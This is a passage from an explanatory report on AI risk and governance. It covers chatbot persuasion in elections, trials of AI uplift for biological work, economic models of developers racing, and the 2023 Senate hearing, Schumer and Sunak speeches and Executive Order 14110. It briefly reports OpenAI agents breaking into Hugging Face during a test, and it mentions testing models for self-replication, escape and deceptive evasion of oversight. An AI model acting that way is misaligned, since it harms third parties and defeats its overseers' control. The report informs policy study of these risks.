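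These results do not contradict the election studies, partly because the two measured different things. The researchers who studied the 2024 elections mostly counted fake images, videos and recordings that many people saw briefly. Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations in which an AI system answered one person's objections, and long conversations of that kind could persuade people even if deepfakes had little effect.

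A chatbot's effect on an election also depends on how many voters talk to it. Participants in an experiment have agreed to take part and are usually paid, while voters can ignore a political message or close the window. Suppose a chatbot changes the vote of 5 in every 100 people who have a full conversation with it. If 2% of voters have such a conversation, it changes one vote in a thousand. The total falls further if the rival party uses a similar chatbot, or if the effect fades before polling day. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in American general elections is zero.

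The low reach may not last, because many people already use chatbots every day and would not need to be lured into a conversation. If half of voters regularly discussed politics with chatbots that favoured one side, the same 5% effect would change 2.5% of votes, enough to decide many elections. Whoever controls a popular chatbot may then be better placed to influence an election than a stranger posting fake pictures. The evidence from 2024 is not very informative about this possibility.

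### Biological weapons and the missing comparison

Concern about biological weapons became prominent in 2023 through warnings from people who had tested the models. In July, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months studying the risk with biosecurity specialists. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge not easily found online or in textbooks, and that current models could supply part of it, though incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would fill the remaining gaps and allow many more people to carry out a large attack. Anthropic published few details because they might help someone build a weapon, so outsiders could not check the work.

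*Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a more public example, a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had named several possible pathogens and suggested ways to proceed, which showed that the safeguards of the time were weak. But the students did not act on the advice, and no second group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show that the chatbots had made anything easier.

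The UK government wrote in its discussion paper that it was unclear whether frontier AI added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies did "not yet control for this". It judged that current systems had a limited effect and reported that experts disagreed about the size of the risk. It noted that unfamiliar laboratory work remained difficult, but expected near-future models to reduce some of these barriers.

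Researchers soon made the comparison, at first using written plans and answers. RAND, an American research organisation, had teams plan a hypothetical attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. In January 2024 it reported no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same month OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, in which participants with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both studies were more informative than the classroom exercise, but a good written plan does not show that its author could carry it out, since laboratory work depends heavily on practice.

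### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested this practical ability in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. Both groups attempted real laboratory tasks chosen to represent skills relevant to the risk. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

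The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, which is too few to measure the effect precisely. On a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet to six in favour of AI, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate. The trial rules out a much larger effect, such as AI enabling a third of the novices to finish.

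The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Its members also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance, but a small benefit seems more likely than none.

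This trial is the best available test of Amodei's forecast because the participants did the work in the summer of 2025, two years after his testimony and at the early end of his range. AI had not filled in all the gaps for novices by then. The later end of the range fell in the summer of 2026, and nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with models from that year.

Newer models might help novices more for reasons other than knowing more biology. Novices often fail because they do not notice a mistake, which a model following their work through a camera might detect. Users are also getting better at using AI. But models already did well on written biology tests before the trial, and using them did not make the novices much more successful. The higher scores of 2026 models therefore justify repeating the experiment, but they are a poor basis for predicting its result.

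The trial also recruited only novices. Trained scientists already have the practical skills that most of the participants lacked, so they might save a lot of time with advice the participants could not use. But there are far fewer trained scientists than novices, and they would need less help. Companies have had to choose safeguards without knowing how large either effect is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, although it had not established that the model would.

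## The economic theory: when private incentives leave too much risk

Even a company that knew exactly how dangerous its model was might release it too early. Economists expect this whenever a firm collects the gains from a risky decision while others bear much of the harm. The argument holds even if the company isn't reckless, and it applies both to a chatbot that helps fraudsters and to a system that people might be unable to control.

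### A developer's gain and other people's losses

The UK government made this argument in its discussion paper of October 2023 by comparing AI with carbon emissions. A company that emits carbon suffers only a tiny part of the climate damage it causes, so it has too little reason to emit less. Economists call the damage to everyone else an externality. An AI developer likewise earns the revenue from a new model while society bears many of the harms. For example, a person who finds fake intimate images of herself online was probably never a customer of the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

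As an invented example of this incentive, suppose a firm can earn £100 million by releasing a model early. There is a 1% chance that the model then causes £20 billion of harm, so the expected harm is £200 million. The firm would pay 10% of any harm through lawsuits, fines and lost business.

| £ million (invented figures) | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | +100 | +100 |
| Expected cost of harm | −20 | −200 |
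| Net result | +80 | −100 |

A firm that cares only about profit will release the model, although society would be better off if it did not. Suppose also that £20 million of testing would cut the chance of disaster to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall by £160 million, and releasing the tested model would benefit society by £40 million. But the firm would save only £16 million, less than the test costs, so it would skip the test.

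In the table, the firm's earnings are society's entire gain. If customers also received benefits worth £150 million more than they paid, even the untested release would leave society £50 million better off, and banning it would be a mistake. A firm's profit is therefore a poor guide to whether a release is worthwhile, but the externality argument alone is not enough to identify which releases are harmful.

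Customers can correct part of the problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its model to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This is a good reason to expect developers to fix faults that affect their customers, but a much weaker reason to expect protection for people who deal with neither the developer nor its customers.

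### Why developers might race

Competition between developers can make the problem worse. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The UK government warned of a "race to the bottom", in which even a developer that wanted strict safety standards would hesitate to adopt them alone. Countries face a similar problem if they think others will not restrain their own companies.

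*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence of this behaviour. People who fell behind a rival tended to make less safe choices. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, the race was short, and a player's unsafe choices endangered only that player. Real developers can pass much of the risk on to others, so they may have even less reason to be careful.

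Economists have also tried to work out how strong the pressure to race is. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers several labs that share the danger of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. Slower work gives safety research more time. Each lab therefore compares the danger that another month's delay would remove with what the delay would cost it. In equilibrium, it stops slowing down when a month's delay removes no more danger than this hurdle:

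Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's eventual value, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning. Under a rule that applies to all labs, the hurdle is only r. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only its own share of the harm. The second term is the reward for beating the others, which disappears when all labs slow down together.

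With three labs and Gan's illustrative values, the hurdle is 33 times as high when the labs race as when they follow a common rule. Racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ to make the labs in the model race at that speed. These figures are therefore not evidence about real companies. The model's results about remedies are more useful. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule does. If a regulator made every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%, partly because the labs would respond by racing faster. For the same reason,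 Gan doubts that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but sets no limit on speed, will slow the race.

Labs in Gan's model choose one pace and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety knowledge would raise them by 5%. Two equally advanced firms would then both prefer to keep pace if racing carried a constant risk of disaster of more than 5% a year.

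Even when firms prefer restraint, each may still gain by racing ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the danger is low, may race or hold back when it is intermediate, and cannot sustain racing in equilibrium when it is high. Firms might therefore slow down without government intervention, but only if they know how large the danger is and can see what their rival is doing. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

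### What governments could not check

In 2023, a regulator would have had few tools for correcting these incentives. The UK government described safety testing of frontier AI as ad hoc, with no established standards. Aviation, healthcare and nuclear power have long-established ways of checking safety, but international standards bodies were still working on AI. Governments also had little capacity to check developers' claims independently. Britain has since built some of that capacity in its AI Security Institute.

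Developers knew what data they had used, how their unreleased models performed and which safeguards had failed in testing. A government usually learned these things only if a company told it. In the invented example, if the probability of disaster were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected harm would be £20 million and society would gain £80 million from early release. A regulator that could not tell which probability was correct might ban a useful product or allow a dangerous one.

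Compulsory disclosure would reduce this gap, but developers cannot disclose what they do not know. The UK government noted that tests of a model's behaviour cannot cover every weakness, and that researchers had explained the internal causes of only a small fraction of behaviours, in models much smaller than the commercial ones. The company and the regulator may therefore both be guessing about the gravest risks, though the company has a stronger motive to guess optimistically.

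### Acemoglu and Lensman: waiting in order to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (July 2023), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman asked whether society should ever slow the spread of a technology that raises growth. Their model has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. People become more optimistic the longer they go without a disaster, but if one happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back to the old technology.

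The model has a social planner who counts all gains and losses. If the technology suits every sector equally well, the planner should adopt it in a sector when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g₁)]

The left side is this year's gain, the sector's output with the new technology (N) minus its output with the old (O). The right side is the expected loss. Its first part is the product of the current probability that the technology is harmful (μ), the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is harmful (λ), and the chance that the sector could not switch back (η). The part in brackets is the value of the old output the sector would lose for good, plus the amount by which damage would exceed the new output. Damage is δ times the new output, ρ is the discount rate, and g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

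Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the result with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. They set damage at one to five times a sector's output, discount the future at 4% a year, and let the old technology grow at 2%. The two technologies start equally productive.

Suppose the new technology grows at 2.6%. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one has fallen to about 8%, and the new technology produces about 13% more than the old. Under the condition, a sector where damage would equal output should now adopt, because its expected loss is about 11% of its old output, but a sector where damage would be five times output should wait, because its expected loss is 78% of its old output. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

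The paper's most surprising result is that faster growth in the new technology can delay its full adoption. If the technology grows at 3.8%, the first sectors adopt after about nine years instead of 18, by the same condition, but full adoption takes almost 60 years. This is because the model assumes that damage grows with the technology's abilities. A permanent loss that grows at 3.8% and is discounted at 4% counts for 500 times its first year's size, compared with about 71 times at 2.6% growth, so the most dangerous sectors have to wait much longer.

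The long delay thus depends on damage that is large, permanent and growing. In the published version of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also discuss damage that is smaller than the output the technology produces. In that case, faster growth leads to faster adoption, though some caution is still worthwhile.

Private firms use the same condition but count only their own damages, so they adopt too early. They may also adopt the technology in the wrong order across sectors. For example, a social media company could profit from a flood of disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. In theory, a tax on each sector equal to the harm its firms ignore would correct this. A single tax on all sectors could delay adoption but could not change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest temporarily barring the technology from the sectors where it could do most harm.

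### Jones: how much risk growth could justify

A few months later the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% for every year people use it, but carries a small risk of extinction each year. They should keep using it until

v(c) = g/δ

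where g is the growth rate and δ is now the yearly extinction risk. The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about six in the United States, where people's choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is five. Life is already worth more than that, at six years' consumption, so people should not use the AI at all. If the risk is 1%, g/δ is ten, and they should use it until higher consumption has raised the value of life from six to ten. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", and halving the risk is enough to change the result from never using the AI to using it for a time.

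How long they should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is one, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich the person is. The value of life then rises slowly and reaches ten only when consumption is 55 times its present level, so people should continue for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. When γ is two, well-being has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of 4%.

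Jones also works out the largest one-time risk worth taking under other assumptions, including infinite consumption and medical advances that halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A 5% risk is far below the limit in the first row. With γ at two, it is almost exactly at the limit for 10% growth, and with γ at three, it is too high even in exchange for infinite consumption. Two people who agree about the danger and the growth could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they use different values of γ. Poorer people gain more well-being from extra consumption, so they should accept more risk than richer people do. This is a problem when a few rich countries make the decision.

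The halved death rate in the last column changes the answer most. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, so medical progress can justify risks that higher income cannot. But the halved death rate is an assumption, and Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that, because it also prevents future generations from existing, would accept less risk.

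### The case against early rules

The main objection to early rules is that delaying AI also harms people. Jones's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm. If AI would halve the death rate, each year's delay would add half a percentage point to a person's chance of dying. For someone who counts only people alive today and ignores income, a one-year pause would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. This comparison overstates the years of life lost to delay, since most people who die in a given year are old. But even if AI had no medical benefits, a rule would do harm by delaying the productivity gains that experiments had measured by 2023.

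Rules may also protect the largest firms. If complying costs £10 million a year, a company with £20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a company with £20 million would spend half. The UK government was already worried that the cost of training models and the advantages of an early lead would leave a few firms in control of the market. As Fudenberg and Koh note, critics of recent proposals to slow AI development warn that government action could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

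This objection is strong if the aim is cheap and varied products, but weaker if the main danger is a race. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two competing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. A rule that kept out new competitors could therefore reduce the danger while raising prices. Gan also describes a way to slow the race without keeping firms out. If every lab published its capabilities research at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs would keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

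Another objection is that regulators know too little to write good rules in advance. *Radical Optionality* notes that governments may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if they act early, but may find it too late to govern the technology at all if they wait. The economist Joshua Gans argues that in many situations, rules applied after harm occurs, particularly legal liability, work better than advance restrictions.

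In the invented example, liability has the advantage of leaving the decision to the firm, which knows most about its own model. The firm skips the test because it pays only 10% of any harm. If courts made it pay more than 12.5%, testing would be profitable, and nobody in government would need to know the probability of disaster.

But a firm has to be able to pay the damages, and 12.5% of £20 billion is £2.5 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are too small to pay for the harm they might cause, which removes one traditional objection to relying on liability. The more serious problem it raises is that when many AI systems interact, a victim may be unable to show which one caused the harm, so the developers would probably escape liability under current law. Liability would also not deter a firm from risking human extinction,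 because nobody would be left to sue it.

### What would decide between them

Liability works best for harms that people can trace and pay for, such as a chatbot's bad financial advice. Controlling a technology in advance is easier to justify when the harm is permanent. In Acemoglu and Lensman's condition, the expected loss falls to zero if every sector can switch back to the old technology, so society should adopt the new one as soon as it is better. A company can likewise withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers, but it cannot get back the copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. The theory therefore supports stricter checks before a company publishes a powerful model than before it sells access to one.

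The case for delay also depends on whether waiting makes the technology safer. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate regardless of what firms do. Gan shows that if safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

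The record since 2023 only partly supports this assumption. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people learned a great deal about how agents behave, and they could not have learned it without building such agents. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use in a few sectors might teach people about misuse or safe use, and that this could justify experiments. But OpenAI's agents were in a test, not on sale to the public, so a rule that delayed release would still have allowed the test. It would not have protected Hugging Face.

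Governments can also pay for the research that would make waiting worthwhile. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even without counting future generations. The right amount depends on how well the spending works. Private firms are unlikely to spend enough themselves, because rivals can use their safety research without paying for it.

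## How policymakers described the concerns and acted on them

Politicians in 2023 compared AI with things their audiences already knew, such as the atom bomb, social media and the loss of jobs to foreign factories, and seldom argued in terms of discount rates and externalities. These comparisons are examples of framing, the choice of which features of an issue to stress. A frame suggests what kind of problem something is and who should solve it, so it can influence policy before the evidence is settled.

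### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, opened its hearing on AI by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership. The demonstration showed his colleagues how easy impersonation had become, though it gave no evidence of how many voters a fake would deceive.

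Blumenthal listed disinformation, housing discrimination, the harassment of women and fraud among the harms that had already occurred. But he said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" for him was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers. Later he read out a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested to Altman that he might have been thinking of jobs.

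Altman did not correct him, but replied that GPT-4 was a tool, not a creature, that it was good at tasks but not at whole jobs, and that it would entirely automate some jobs but also create much better ones. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, then pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment and that Altman had never told the senators what it was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction, but he signed the statement about it two weeks later.

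Blumenthal had turned a warning about human survival into one about jobs, which would have been more familiar to his voters. A senator could easily have left this exchange thinking the dispute was about jobs.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which had spread knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He thought nobody in the room knew, because the answer depended partly on what Americans did. Altman said OpenAI believed AI could be "a printing press moment". Hawley asked mostly about manipulation. He cited a study by MIT and Google researchers in which a language model predicted people's survey answers from the media they consumed. He worried that campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to influence undecided voters.

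### What the senators regretted

Several senators from both parties thought Congress had failed to regulate social media in time. They mainly complained about Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that protects online platforms from most legal liability for what users post. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, described a mother who tells a company three times that its app is being used to bully her child, gets no reply, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, recalled that the government had wanted to give a new industry "breathing space", and he disliked the result.

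The comparison with social media suggested two policies: acting early and making companies liable for harm. Altman agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility and did not claim protection under Section 230. But he objected that ChatGPT is not social media, because people use it alone and its output reaches others only through some other channel. Marcus made a related legal point, that generating content is fundamentally different from reproducing someone else's. The history of social media was therefore more useful for showing the harm of delay than for deciding which rules Congress should write.

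Durbin also acknowledged that the Senate was badly suited to rapid change because its founders had designed it to slow things down. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it harmfully anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. He then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms.

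Altman wanted a new agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw licences. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, including tests of whether it could copy itself and escape. He told another senator that the licences were meant for future, much more powerful systems, so OpenAI's existing products might not have needed one.

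Marcus proposed a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, before any product reached 100 million people. Developers would have to show that the benefits outweighed the harms. A monitoring agency could then recall products, and the government would fund research on making models trustworthy. He also supported an international body for AI safety, which he compared to CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics.

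Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked for "precision regulation" rather than a new agency. This meant rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses. Companies would have to disclose what data they trained a model on, tell people when they were dealing with AI, and assess the effects of high-risk uses. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that rules based on use would be enough, because the same program can have many uses, from writing a joke to helping with election fraud.

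Durbin could not remember large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. The proposals from IBM and OpenAI suited their businesses fairly well. IBM sold AI mainly to other companies for particular purposes, and OpenAI already had the money and staff to meet requirements that might keep out a smaller rival. But Marcus, who had no such product to protect, wanted stricter checks than either company.

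### Schumer's speech of 21 June

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, set out his plans five weeks later at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he named four dangers: job losses, misinformation, "a new age of weaponry", and a technology that nobody could manage. He still called innovation the "north star" of his framework and repeated that Congress should encourage it rather than stifle it.

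Schumer argued that innovation depended on safety, because people who thought AI unsafe would slow or even stop its development. His acronym, SAFE, stood for security, accountability, protecting the foundations of democracy, and explainability, meaning that users should be able to find out why a system gave a particular answer. He included workers' livelihoods under security, alongside protection from hostile states and criminals.

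He spoke about jobs at more length than most leaders that year. Globalisation, he said, had probably increased total wealth but had eliminated tens of millions of jobs and hollowed out whole communities, and Congress had been far too slow to help. The comparison is useful because a country can gain overall while some people lose their work, so a politician who accepts every estimate of higher productivity can still want help for those people.

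He was less careful in describing the present. He said generative AI was already disrupting the livelihoods of tens of millions of people, although the main count of American layoffs had so far included only a few thousand job cuts attributed to AI. He said graduates would be affected too but thought low-paid workers were at greatest risk, whereas better-paid office work had ranked highest in the exposure ratings published in March.

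Schumer proposed a series of "AI Insight Forums" in which developers, scientists, trade unionists and critics would discuss ten topics, including the workforce, national security and "doomsday scenarios". He thought ordinary hearings, with five minutes of questions for each senator, were too slow for the subject. He had already talked to more than 100 developers, executives, researchers and others. He proposed no specific measure for displaced workers.

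In the speech, Schumer described China mainly as a rival in setting rules for AI. He warned that if the United States did not set norms for AI, the Chinese Communist Party might, and democracy could decline. This was an argument for American rules as well as American technology.

### Sunak's speech of 26 October

In June 2023, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, opened London Tech Week with a speech about "a moment of huge opportunity". He wanted Britain to keep its place among the world's technology capitals and go further (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). Four months later, at the Royal Society, he said it would be easy to give a speech about opportunities but that the right thing to do was address people's fears.

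In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists and criminals could use it for attacks, fraud, disinformation or child sexual abuse. He said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, then said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He wanted to act because the consequences would be extremely serious and the developers themselves were warning about them.

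Sunak did not list job losses among the dangers. He mentioned jobs only as something that AI would bring to Britain, along with investment. The omission was deliberate, since Schumer had put job displacement first among the dangers he listed, and British officials had discussed labour market disruption in the paper that accompanied Sunak's speech. Sunak was trying to attract AI companies, so he had an obvious reason to leave job losses out.

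Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", since they were competing to build the best models quickly and only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He still refused to "rush to regulate", because he supported innovation and doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. Instead he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, building on a £100 million taskforce.

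The companies had agreed to give the government access to their models, but no law required it, so the institute could examine a model only if the company provided access. In the same speech Sunak listed almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computers and a further £100 million for the use of AI in medical research.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected Sunak's argument from ignorance. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called it "overly bleak" and said years of research had explained how AI works and mapped its greatest social and ethical risks. He was right about discrimination and privacy, where regulators had plenty of cases to study, but Sunak's argument was stronger for the abilities of models not yet built. According to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*,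 other experts complained that the government still paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to existing harms.

The UK Government's press release on the Bletchley summit, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, gives some support to that complaint. It said the summit would focus on loss of control and on misuse by "non-state actors", for example in cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons. That focus left out misuse by governments. Delegates would also discuss elections, bias, crime and online safety, but the press release did not mention employment.

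### How the frames pointed to different policies

Schumer and Sunak both argued that people would benefit from AI only if they thought it was safe. As Sunak put it, "the future of AI is safe AI". This argument lets a politician support both regulation and industry, but neither man offered evidence that distrust was holding AI back. ChatGPT had spread very quickly without any new safety rules, even though most Americans polled that spring agreed that AI threatened humanity. The argument also limits regulation, because it can't justify a rule that makes people safer but slows development.

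The senators and Sunak also drew opposite conclusions from similar doubts. Blumenthal, Durbin and Schumer thought Congress had acted too late on earlier changes and should hurry this time, even though Schumer admitted that experts were not sure which questions to ask. Sunak thought governments should understand a technology before writing laws about it. The two positions were closer than they sound, because Schumer's forums and Sunak's institute were both ways of learning about AI, and neither imposed requirements on companies.

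The goal of leading rival countries in AI could justify either more rules or fewer. Altman told the Senate that American leadership was "critical", Blumenthal complained that Europe was ahead of the United States on social media and now on AI, and Sunak boasted that Britain was doing more than any other country to keep people safe. In 2023 these speakers mostly meant leadership in writing rules as well as in building models. But people who think that rules slow development can also appeal to leadership to argue for repealing them.

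National security mattered most in practice, because it gave the American president legal powers that concern for workers did not.

### The order of 30 October 2023: what companies had to report

Four days after Sunak's speech, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). The order covered privacy, civil rights, competition and immigration, among other subjects, but placed its strictest requirements on developers of "dual-use foundation models".

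Biden defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked in many contexts, and performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. He gave three examples of such risk:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many kinds of target;
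- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so a company could not avoid the rules by training its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. The third example covers a system that hides what it is doing. It is narrower than loss of control as British officials described it that month, which also included a society gradually handing over decisions to AI until it could not take them back.

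The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require developers to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued testing guidance, these reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software weaknesses, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

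Nobody can know before training what a model will be able to do, so the order temporarily used computing power as a substitute for capability. The duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that size could reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days if it ran at its theoretical maximum.

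Altman had asked for licences, compulsory safety tests and audits. Biden adopted something like the tests, including the one for self-replication, but required companies only to report the results, not to pass. The reporting rules gave the commerce secretary no power to stop a release. Reporting would have narrowed the gap between what developers and officials knew, a problem central to the economic theory, but it would not have settled what officials should do with the information.

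The order also told the defence and homeland security departments to run pilot projects in which AI would find and fix weaknesses in government software, to help protect it from cyberattacks. American cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that might help with cyberattacks. They would also have to make foreign resellers verify their customers' identities.

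### What the order did for workers

The order began by naming the displacement of workers among the dangers of irresponsible AI, and one of its eight principles gave workers "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". The section on workers then required the following:

- The president's economic advisers had 180 days to report on AI's effects on the labour market.
- The labour secretary had 180 days to report on how well agencies could support displaced workers, including through unemployment insurance, and to suggest new laws or programmes.
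- The labour secretary also had to publish best practices for employers, covering displacement, job quality and the collection of data about employees. Other agencies would then "consider" encouraging their use.
- Further guidance would remind employers who used AI to monitor or assist staff that they still had to pay them for all the hours they worked.
- The National Science Foundation, which funds research, would give priority to AI education and training within its existing programmes.

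None of these gave money to displaced workers or imposed new duties on employers. The guidance on pay restated existing law. Blumenthal had called job loss his biggest nightmare, and Schumer had put it first in his list of dangers, but the order mostly called for studies and advice on it.

The reason was partly legal. A president could use the Defense Production Act to demand information about weapons and infrastructure, but could not create a new unemployment benefit without Congress. The limited evidence was also a reason for caution. Economists had published estimates of jobs' exposure to AI and the results of a few experiments, but had not documented large job losses, and it is hard to design a retraining programme without knowing who will need it.

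This does not fully explain the difference, because the evidence for dangerous capabilities was also thin. Biden responded to both uncertainties by asking for information, but he required AI companies to report on their models and left officials to research the effects on jobs themselves. He could have tried to require employers to report when they replaced staff with AI, but the order does not mention this option. Such reports would have helped the economists who were still arguing about payroll data three years later. Perhaps his lawyers doubted that he had the power to require them.

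### The same sentences in Washington, Tokyo and Brussels

Seven companies had promised in July to test future models for several of the same dangers. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full list of eight commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to test whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, replicate themselves, or show bias. They also agreed to protect models from theft, publish the models' limitations, and develop ways to mark images and sound as AI-generated.

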